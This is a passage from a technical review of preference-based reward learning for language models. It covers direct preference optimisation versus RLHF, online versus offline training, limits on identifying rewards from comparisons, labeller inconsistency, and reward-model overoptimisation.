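These results support the claim that demonstrations contain information about a reward that ordinary fine-tuning does not fully use. They don't show that demonstrations can replace comparisons, because none of the three methods was tested against RLHF trained on a similar amount of human work. Two of them also create comparisons of their own. Zeng and colleagues assume that every demonstration is better than the model's own response, an assumption that becomes less reliable as the model improves. R-AIRL uses the expert's final answer as an answer key to sort the model's solutions into good and bad, but few requests for a poem or advice come with a final answer to match.

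Comparisons and demonstrations share a formula, but they also differ in how much information the learner has about the person's options. The learner is given the exact two trajectories the person compared, but for a demonstration it has to assume what the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to a worse reward.

Suppose the best of the three trajectories in the first example is a backflip, and the demonstrator can't do one. They will produce the second trajectory 73% of the time, the third 27% of the time and the first never. A learner that assumes all three were possible will conclude that the backflip is the worst. The same person would still prefer the backflip in a comparison. IRL could avoid the mistake if it knew the demonstrator's limits, but nobody has a list of what a particular person could have written or programmed.

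Demonstrations and comparisons also provide different information. If a perfectly reliable person demonstrates one of ten trajectories, the learner knows that it is the best, which rules out nine-tenths of the possible rankings, while a single comparison rules out only half. But further demonstrations from that person would repeat the same trajectory and never show how the other nine compare with each other, whereas a comparison can involve any two of them.

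An unreliable demonstrator does reveal something about worse behaviour, but often very slowly. If the three rewards were 20, 1 and 0, the second trajectory would appear about once in 180 million demonstrations, but someone comparing the second and third would prefer the second 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning depends on such distinctions because a policy that starts badly can improve only if the reward separates its less bad attempts from its worse ones. In the 2017 experiments, labellers could reward the first small movements towards a backflip, which no competent demonstrator would have shown.

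## The view that the reward model can be dropped, and the tests of it

A policy can learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. This appeals to developers for practical reasons, because PPO requires them to run four networks at once (the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function) and to keep generating new responses from the policy throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call the procedure complex and often unstable, and replace it with a single stage of supervised training.

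### How direct preference optimisation works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

reward = β × log(best policy's probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The rearranged formula recovers a reward from a policy. For a given prompt, the responses with the highest rewards are those whose probability has risen most relative to the reference policy. The last term is hard to compute because Z is a sum over every response the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of the two responses being compared, and Z cancels in that difference because it depends only on the prompt.

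The reward model's training loss then becomes a loss for the policy:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(y₁) / ref(y₁)) − β × log(π(y₂) / ref(y₂)))

Here y₁ is the response the labeller chose, y₂ is the one they rejected, π is the probability of a response under the policy, and ref is its probability under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues call β × log(π / ref) the implicit reward.

The earlier example with two responses can serve as a check. The reference policy gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the rewards were 0 and 1, and with β at 0.5 the best policy's probabilities were 0.35 and 0.65. Working backwards, the implicit reward of the first response is 0.5 × log(0.35 / 0.8), or −0.41, and that of the second is 0.5 × log(0.65 / 0.2), or 0.59. The difference is 1, the same as between the original rewards. Both values are 0.41 below the original rewards because β × log Z is 0.41.

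Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that people prefer the second response 73% of the time. If they do, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities for the two responses are 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF without computing the rewards.

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. The weight is 0.5 at the start, falls to 0.27 once the chosen response's implicit reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and would be 0.73 if it were 1 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

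"Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) also proves that, under mild assumptions, the change of variables loses no generality. For any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and this difference affects neither the comparisons between responses nor the best policy. DPO therefore removes the reward network but still infers a reward, which the policy represents.

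*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) does something similar for control tasks such as moving a robot. Like inverse soft Q-learning, it trains a function Q instead of a reward model, then recovers the reward from Q and uses it in the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs of clips. Adding a constant to every reward leaves that loss unchanged but changes Q, so a further penalty keeps the implied rewards small. In simulated control and robotics tests, the method was competitive with approaches with large reward networks, and its results varied less between runs. For a task with only one decision, such as choosing a whole response at once, it reduces to DPO.

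### Early results

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. For any given divergence from the reference policy, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

They then used the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with human-written ones and PPO's won 26%. Cloning only the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model, which suggests that much of the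 useful information was in the rejected summaries.

For conversation, they applied DPO to Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They could not get an available PPO-trained model to beat even the original Pythia model, so they compared DPO with a method that samples 128 responses and returns the one a reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well with a fraction of the computation. The results show that DPO can match the PPO implementations available in 2023 on models with up to 6 billion parameters, though a better-tuned PPO might have done better.

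### Why the two routes should agree

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask why developers of the most capable models still train a reward model when direct training is much simpler. They call a method offline if it trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO does. In online methods, the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them.

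They first prove that, under ideal conditions, fitting a separate reward model does not change the resulting policy. Suppose again that people prefer the second of two responses 73% of the time. For simplicity, the objective adds the policy's entropy to the reward instead of using a reference policy. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the responses 0 and 1. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(0) and exp(1), so they are 0.27 and 0.73. Direct training treats the policy's log-probabilities as the rewards and looks for the policy that best predicts the choices, which gives the same probabilities.

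The general theorem requires that reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and that optimisation is exact. The best-fitting reward is then the log-probability of the best-fitting policy, and that policy is also the best one for that reward. This holds however few comparisons there are. A second version includes a reference policy and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same result, provided the network can represent the best policies.

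Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for SPIN, a method that learns from demonstrations by comparing them with the model's own responses. On average, one variant of SPIN makes exactly the same update as supervised fine-tuning.

The success of RLHF is even more surprising in light of information theory. By the data-processing inequality, a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The policy does not create new human judgments by writing more responses for the reward model to score. Training the policy through a reward model, instead of directly on the comparisons, can therefore lose information but not add any.

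### An experiment in which they disagree

Swamy and colleagues then tested both methods on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Every model began with supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. For the offline method, they trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons.

For the online method, they added one layer to a copy of the fine-tuned model and trained it as a reward model on the same comparisons. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and the reward model ranked them. They then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries, again using DPO. Both methods used the same human data, starting model, loss and settings, so only the pairs of summaries differed.

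Swamy and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and used GPT-4o to judge the results on 600 prompts. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the online method led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the lead stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

Both methods trained for the same number of steps, so longer training does not explain the online method's advantage. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass of offline DPO did. The reward model could thus still improve a policy that had learned from the same comparisons.

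The additional online round also improved the policy on the objective that both methods are meant to optimise, which rewards predicting the data and penalises moving away from the reference policy. The result therefore does not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments. Weak tuning of DPO is also an unlikely cause, since Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning it and report higher scores for it than earlier work did.

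"Online" has a limited meaning here, because the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before the training round, whereas PPO collects new responses throughout training.

### Six possible explanations

Swamy and colleagues consider six explanations for the gap between theory and experiment.

Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024, after rejecting several alternatives, that the policy's own responses are more useful training examples. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has identified how these responses help, since their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. In principle, a developer could even compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling any responses. But Swamy and colleagues reject the explanation by argument alone, and their argument concerns only what information is available. Training might still make better use of that information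 with some examples than with others.

**DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference policy.** The KL penalty in RLHF is an average over the policy's own responses, so it rises when the policy starts writing responses that the reference policy would be unlikely to write. DPO's loss covers only the responses in the dataset. In 2024, Song and colleagues proved that, for this reason, offline methods need comparisons covering more of the possible responses than RLHF does. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but not that it explains all of it. They note that adding a KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap, that some methods do well with no reference policy, and that both methods in their own experiment used the same form of regularisation.

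Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training data by adding prompts from the fine-tuning stage, and the win rate barely changed. This counts against the hypothesis that extra summaries help training by making the search easier without adding information, as filling in extra squares makes a sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the solution. If that were the reason, still more summaries should have helped further.

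Reward models might learn better than policies from varied data such as the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models. To test whether this explains the advantage of online training, Swamy and colleagues made a narrower dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved the model that had finished offline DPO, which this explanation does not predict.

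In the same test, the two methods now did about equally well when both started from the fine-tuned model, and this result deserves more weight. Swamy and colleagues found it unsurprising, because the reward model was only relabelling the kind of summaries that GPT-4o had already labelled. But it suggests that much of the 10 to 12 points came from training on the policy's own summaries, which the offline method now had too. That supports the explanation they had rejected by argument.

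**Reward models work better on unfamiliar responses.** Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, a policy whose log-probabilities served as the reward, and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model was the best at predicting held-out human choices, and DPO's implicit reward was the worst. The order was the same when each picked the best of many new summaries. The ordinary reward model was therefore already better on familiar responses, so Swamy and colleagues still had to explain why the same network learns people's choices better when it scores whole responses.

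Swamy and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging is simpler to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction for every cell. Ng and Russell argued for learning a reward on the same grounds, but they assumed that the reward was simpler than the policy, and modern reward models are often as large as the policies they train.

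They answer that large networks tend to learn simple functions from little data even when they could represent complicated ones. The reward model learns a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best for some simple rule. DPO has to search among all policies. Its implicit reward doesn't make the search easier, because that reward is computed from the policy by taking logarithms and so already contains the solution to the planning problem that reinforcement learning solves when it turns a reward into a policy.

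In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Swamy and colleagues say the benefit is that less data is needed. If so, the benefit should disappear with unlimited comparisons. Their experiment showed no sign of this, which they take to mean that they had far too little data to determine the best policy.

### Trying to remove the advantage

If judging is easier than writing, a small reward model should be able to judge a large model's summaries. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and that larger ones did no better.

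They also looked for tasks where judging an answer should be no easier than writing one, and predicted that online training would lose its advantage there. One task was to summarise a post in two words, which is about as hard to do as to judge. GPT-4o supplied the summaries and the preferences, and online training improved the offline model's win rate by only about 1 point.

In the other task, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with the human-written one. To apply this measure perfectly, a judge would have to know the human summary for every post, and anyone who knew that could write it out. Online training did not improve the results here, but another pass of offline DPO helped slightly, so there was still room to improve.

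Both predictions came true, but other explanations would predict the same results. In a two-word summary, an early mistake can affect only one later word, so the online advantage should also shrink if it came from training on the model's own text. With ROUGE-L, the reward model is not given the human summary of a new post and has to predict what it contains. If it predicts badly, it would not help, however hard judging is compared with writing. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found the least evidence against their preferred explanation. All their experiments use models with at most 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts.

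Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that a policy used as a judge can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. They agree that implicit rewards like DPO's often rank responses less accurately than ordinary reward models, but their proof challenges the closely related idea that this happens because the policy must learn to do both.

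Razin and colleagues show that the implicit reward can be at least δ higher for every correct answer than for any incorrect one, even if the policy writes correct answers at most exp(δ / β) times as often as the reference policy. With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy may find one only once in 135 million and still rank every pair correctly.

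They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, trained as an implicit reward model, picked out the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs but could not write any valid routes itself. The figure for an ordinary reward model was 98.0% of pairs.

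Razin and colleagues instead blame how each type of reward model represents a response. An ordinary reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole text, so training on one response also affects others with a similar meaning. An implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, so raising it for one response may leave it unchanged, or even lower it, for a paraphrase. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit reward models did worse than ordinary ones when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

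These results weaken Swamy and colleagues' claim that DPO's implicit reward predicts people's choices less well because it is as complicated as a policy. They do not cast doubt on the advantage of online training. The Hamiltonian cycle results also show that direct training can produce a policy that fits the comparisons almost perfectly without learning to produce what people prefer.

### Exposure bias

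A fine-tuned language model is trained on text written by people but has to continue text it generated itself, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. The car trained by behavioral cloning had the same problem. DPO often has it too, because the responses in a fixed dataset may come from other models. Reinforcement learning avoids it by training the policy on text that the policy generates.

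RLHF might therefore owe more of its success to correcting exposure bias than to surpassing the demonstrations. Developers put a lot of effort into collecting good demonstrations, which are harder to surpass. In the reward scores Meta published for its Llama 2 models in 2023, the version fine-tuned on annotators' responses was already close to the versions trained with RLHF.

But correcting exposure bias should at best bring a model up to the level of the people it imitates. The summarisation models of Stiennon and colleagues beat the human-written summaries, but their demonstrations came from ordinary Reddit users. The doubt is stronger where experts write the demonstrations.

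Swamy and colleagues question the exposure-bias explanation for a different reason. A self-driving car can learn from practice on the road to steer back into its lane, but a language model cannot delete a token it has already written. Unless the model can backtrack, training on its own mistakes does not obviously teach it to recover from them.

This objection seems strongest for short texts. A model with enough room can use a later sentence to correct a wrong step, but the summaries in their experiment had at most 53 tokens. Training on its own text can also teach a model to avoid openings that tend to lead to bad endings, which would help even if recovery were impossible.

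### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the policy writes fresh responses. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on requests from real ChatGPT users, where a reward model scored the responses, and separately on mathematics problems, where the answers were checked automatically. In the offline condition, the starting model wrote all the responses before training. In the online condition, the latest version of the policy wrote new ones for every update. In the semi-online conditions, they replaced the model writing the responses with the latest version only every few updates.

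They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no value function. It samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges responses to ordinary requests.

| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
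|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh responses helped a lot, but they did not have to be completely fresh. On the mathematics problems, refreshing them only every 100 updates gave 58.9%, as good as any other method. Developers could therefore generate responses in large batches, which is more efficient, and still get most of the benefit.

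The experiment does not test dropping the reward model, because even its offline condition used the starting model's own responses and, for ordinary requests, the reward model's scores, much like the online method of Swamy and colleagues. It shows that DPO's loss and a reward model can work together, since using both gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval. A developer can therefore give up PPO and still keep the reward model and on-policy sampling.

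A smaller test in *Programming by Backprop* (2025) gave a similar result. On random arithmetic programs, DPO did considerably better than supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO did better still. The paper suggests that DPO gained from training on wrong answers as well as right ones, and that GRPO may have gained from on-policy data.

The results of such comparisons can depend on details that have little to do with the choice of method. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that supervised fine-tuning learns an implicit reward just as DPO does, but with no effective penalty for moving away from the original model. They therefore lowered the learning rate for fine-tuning, then ran DPO as usual. In one case, this one change raised the final model's win rate from 15.6% to 21.5%.

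Results on mathematics are less consistent. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 examples with GRPO on 10,000 problems. In GRPO, the policy wrote eight solutions to each problem. The table shows scores on one test, Math, and on how many of six tests GRPO scored higher.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Tests on which GRPO scored higher |
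|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 46.5 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 59.1 | 67.2 | 73.3 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 42.7 | 46.5 | 43.4 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 5 of 6 |

On-policy training did better in most comparisons, but for DeepSeekMath it barely improved on the starting model and usually did worse than imitation. So an advantage measured on one family of models may not carry over to another.

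Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, report evidence that better imitation can close the gap. They rewrite supervised fine-tuning as a form of reinforcement learning that rewards only the demonstrated response and weights each update by one divided by the response's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a weight of 100, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets about 1.1. They argue that the large weights make the model memorise unusual details. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels the weight.

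With Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 15.9% to 18.0%, and dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 31.6%. In a separate mathematics experiment that also used rewards, Wu and colleagues report that dynamic fine-tuning beat DPO and matched or exceeded PPO and GRPO on a single small model. When Gan and colleagues tested dynamic fine-tuning on the same model, it beat GRPO on four of six tests but lost on Math by 64.4 to 66.0.

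Gan and colleagues' method trains on a group of eight solutions to each problem, with one from an expert, three from a larger model and four from the policy. It reinforces the solutions that score above the group's average and limits the weight on improbable tokens. On the Qwen and DeepSeek models, it scored higher than both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in 16 of 18 tests.

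## Whether a learned reward captures what people want

These methods train a policy towards the reward that best explains people's choices, whether or not they use a separate reward network. That reward can differ from what people want even if all the labellers agree, because more than one reward may explain the same choices and people may not choose in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A policy trained hard enough on an imperfect reward will exploit its errors.

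### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between their rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. This does not affect the policy, but it could mislead a developer who used the scores to find which kinds of prompt the model handles badly.

The zero point does matter in tasks that can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid in which the learner loses 1 point at every step until it reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 points are added to every step, the learner gains 1 point each time, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Yet both rewards predict the same choices between clips of equal length, because the extra points cancel.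 Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length. A reward model for text avoids the problem by scoring each complete response once, however long it is.

Comparisons can also fail to determine when rewards occur. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which changes to a reward could not be detected even with unlimited data. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number to every state and, ignoring discounting, adds to each step's reward the new state's number minus the old state's.

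For example, a two-step trajectory might have rewards of 1 and 4, with the numbers 0, 3 and 0 attached to its three states. The shaped rewards are 1 + 3 − 0 = 4 and 4 + 0 − 3 = 1. The total is still 5, so choices between complete trajectories cannot distinguish the shaped rewards from the original ones. This ambiguity is harmless for training because shaping never changes which policies are optimal, as Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

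Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers reveal how much better one result is than another only through their mistakes, so perfect labellers reveal only the order. The order is not enough to choose between actions when results depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 points or produce a win. If the win is worth 11 points, the risky action is better by half a point on average, but if it is worth 9, the safe action is better by half a point. A perfect labeller ranks the three results in the same order either way, so the comparisons do not show which action to take.

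How often labellers make mistakes would settle the matter in theory, but only with a great deal of data. Labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model would wrongly prefer the safe result to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and to a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Skalse and colleagues warn that this information depends very heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

The size of a difference in reward matters for language models too, because developers weigh reward against the KL penalty. In the earlier example with two responses, the reference policy gave the second a probability of 0.2, and a reward 1 point higher raised this to 0.65. A reward 5 points higher would raise it to 0.9998. A labeller who never makes mistakes would prefer the second response in both cases.

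Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these ambiguities do no harm if developers use the reward only to find the best policy for the environment where they collected the data. The notable exception is the ambiguity left by perfect comparisons. Using the reward in a different environment is riskier, especially if it was learned from demonstrations. On an icy road, for example, steering left might move the car into the left lane only half the time. A driver's demonstrations reveal only the average value of steering left, so a reward of 1 for either result explains them as well as a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure. On a dry road, where steering always works, steering left is worth 1 under the first reward and 2 under the second.

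Noisy comparisons of clips avoid this problem because they reveal the value of each result separately. But no data can determine the reward for events that were impossible during training. A similar limit probably applies when a chatbot receives a type of request that no labeller saw.

### Separating goals from mistakes

These results all assume that the learner knows how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. A perfect maximiser of a reward r acts the same as a perfect minimiser of −r, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. The same behaviour also fits a person who wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and a person whose only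 goal at each moment is to do whatever they are doing.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because anyone who can describe the maximiser can describe the minimiser by adding two minus signs. They also argue that the absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those shoppers has to include this bias and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account in which they want to do exactly what they do needs no such detail. This second argument is less secure than the first, and they present it as a conjecture.

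They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

Developers who use RLHF make an assumption of this kind when they treat the chosen response as the better one. It rules out a labeller who always picks the response they like least, and few people would object to that. Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. If labellers tend to choose longer responses, they may value the extra detail, or they may mistake length for quality. Both explanations fit the comparisons but call for different policies, so the ambiguity matters even if the reward is used only for training. More comparisons of the same kind will not resolve it, so a developer needs other evidence,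 such as labellers' reasons for their choices or a set of questions with known answers.

Fairly weak assumptions can be enough if a system only needs to learn what someone likes best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still discovering their own tastes, such as a film viewer trying out genres. The only assumption is that the viewer's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. A system that always predicts the viewer's most recent choice then loses only slightly more in total than the viewer loses while learning.

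No method is guaranteed to recover how much such a viewer likes each genre, though, because the viewer may settle on a favourite without showing how close the others came. If the viewer instead keeps choosing less-liked genres, but less often, in a Bradley-Terry-like pattern, the sizes of the rewards can be recovered from how often each genre is chosen.

### What people base their comparisons on

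The 2017 method assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues object that people also consider what would happen after the clip ends. In one of their examples, the first clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and in the second a car scrapes the wall but escapes. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the summed reward favours the first, but most people would probably prefer the second.

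They propose using regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = value of the first state − (sum of the clip's rewards + value of the last state)

The value of a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there. Suppose two clips on the grid, where each step has a reward of −1, both start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the clip where the learner moves towards the goal, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In the clip where it moves away, the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The summed reward is −2 in both, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip. With regret in place of summed reward, the same formula gives a 98% chance that they prefer the clip where the learner moves towards the goal.

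To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game about driving a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step lost a small number of points that depended on the road. After practising, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed workers who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

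On comparisons held back for testing, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the summed-reward model had 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people actually made.

Policies trained on the regret model's rewards also performed better. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, they reached near-optimal play more often. With 180 or more, both models' policies always reached it, although the regret model's nearly always scored higher.

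The advantage is fairly small, and using regret makes learning harder because the learner has to estimate how well the best policy would do from each state. This estimate changes whenever the reward estimate changes. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers deliberately made this difficult by designing a game in which bad moves were obvious but the best moves were not.

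The choice between these models may not matter for a chatbot's individual responses. Knox and colleagues note that the models make the same predictions when two clips start in the same state, involve no chance and both run to the end of the task. Two complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them. The models could differ when a labeller judges a reply in the middle of a conversation or the first hour of a long programming job.

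### Whether the answers express preferences at all

Both models assume that labellers have preferences to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sometimes they do not. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Later research found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, using whatever the question brings to mind. They therefore choose differently when the same treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality".

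Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer and propose a different treatment for each.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a view on the spot, which changes with the context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
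| Measurement artefact | The labeller misreads the task or the response | Correct the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | The labeller has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Use it for training |

To tell them apart, a developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the responses or ask about other cases that involve the same value. Different answers on different days suggest that the labeller has no real view, and sensitivity to wording suggests a view formed on the spot. These checks don't detect when labellers consistently interpret a question in different ways. For example, one labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Finding such differences requires interviews or statistical comparisons between groups.

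Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

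In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were, including three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

The researchers also classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical PRISM items clearly different scores: 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and only 1 as a genuine preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the figures do not measure how common non-attitudes are among all answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two actual responses is sometimes more direct, and that when one response is clearly better, many choices probably reflect stable preferences.

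Random answers do limited damage to a reward model. If 90% of people who have a preference choose the same response, the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is 2.2. If 30% of all answers are random, that response's share falls to 78% and the difference to about 1.3, but it still has the higher reward.

Inconsistency is more serious when it leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Strictness might produce consistency, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to vary. The results therefore do not prove that the inconsistent raters were too lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

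Averaging also does not remove a bias that many labellers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might change what labellers reward. Suppose rested labellers choose a measured response over an effusive one 60% of the time, and strained labellers do so 40% of the time. If strained labellers supply 70% of the labels, the effusive response wins 54% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes that figure more precise. There are no data on this hypothesis so far. Most of the public evidence about strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not people who rank responses.

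Repeating every question would be expensive, but a developer could repeat a small sample. Nobody has established how much checking it would take to noticeably improve the data.

### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

A reward model that is accurate on average still overrates some responses, and training makes those responses more common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects quality. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

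The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score. For optimisation, they used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the proxy selects one.

At first both scores rose. Later the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

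best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 responses, and falls to 0.75 when d is 3, or the best of about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

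Larger reward models reached higher gold scores, and their coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that the peak could be predicted. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a clear improvement, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. Larger policies gained less from training but did not overoptimise more.

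In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against divergence, but did not raise the score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n for the same gain.

Ordinary noise explains only part of the problem. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same spread, then picking responses with high proxy scores still raises the gold score. On average, it rises half as much as the proxy score, because the other half of the proxy's gain is noise. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be of another kind, such as larger errors on responses unlike those in its training data.

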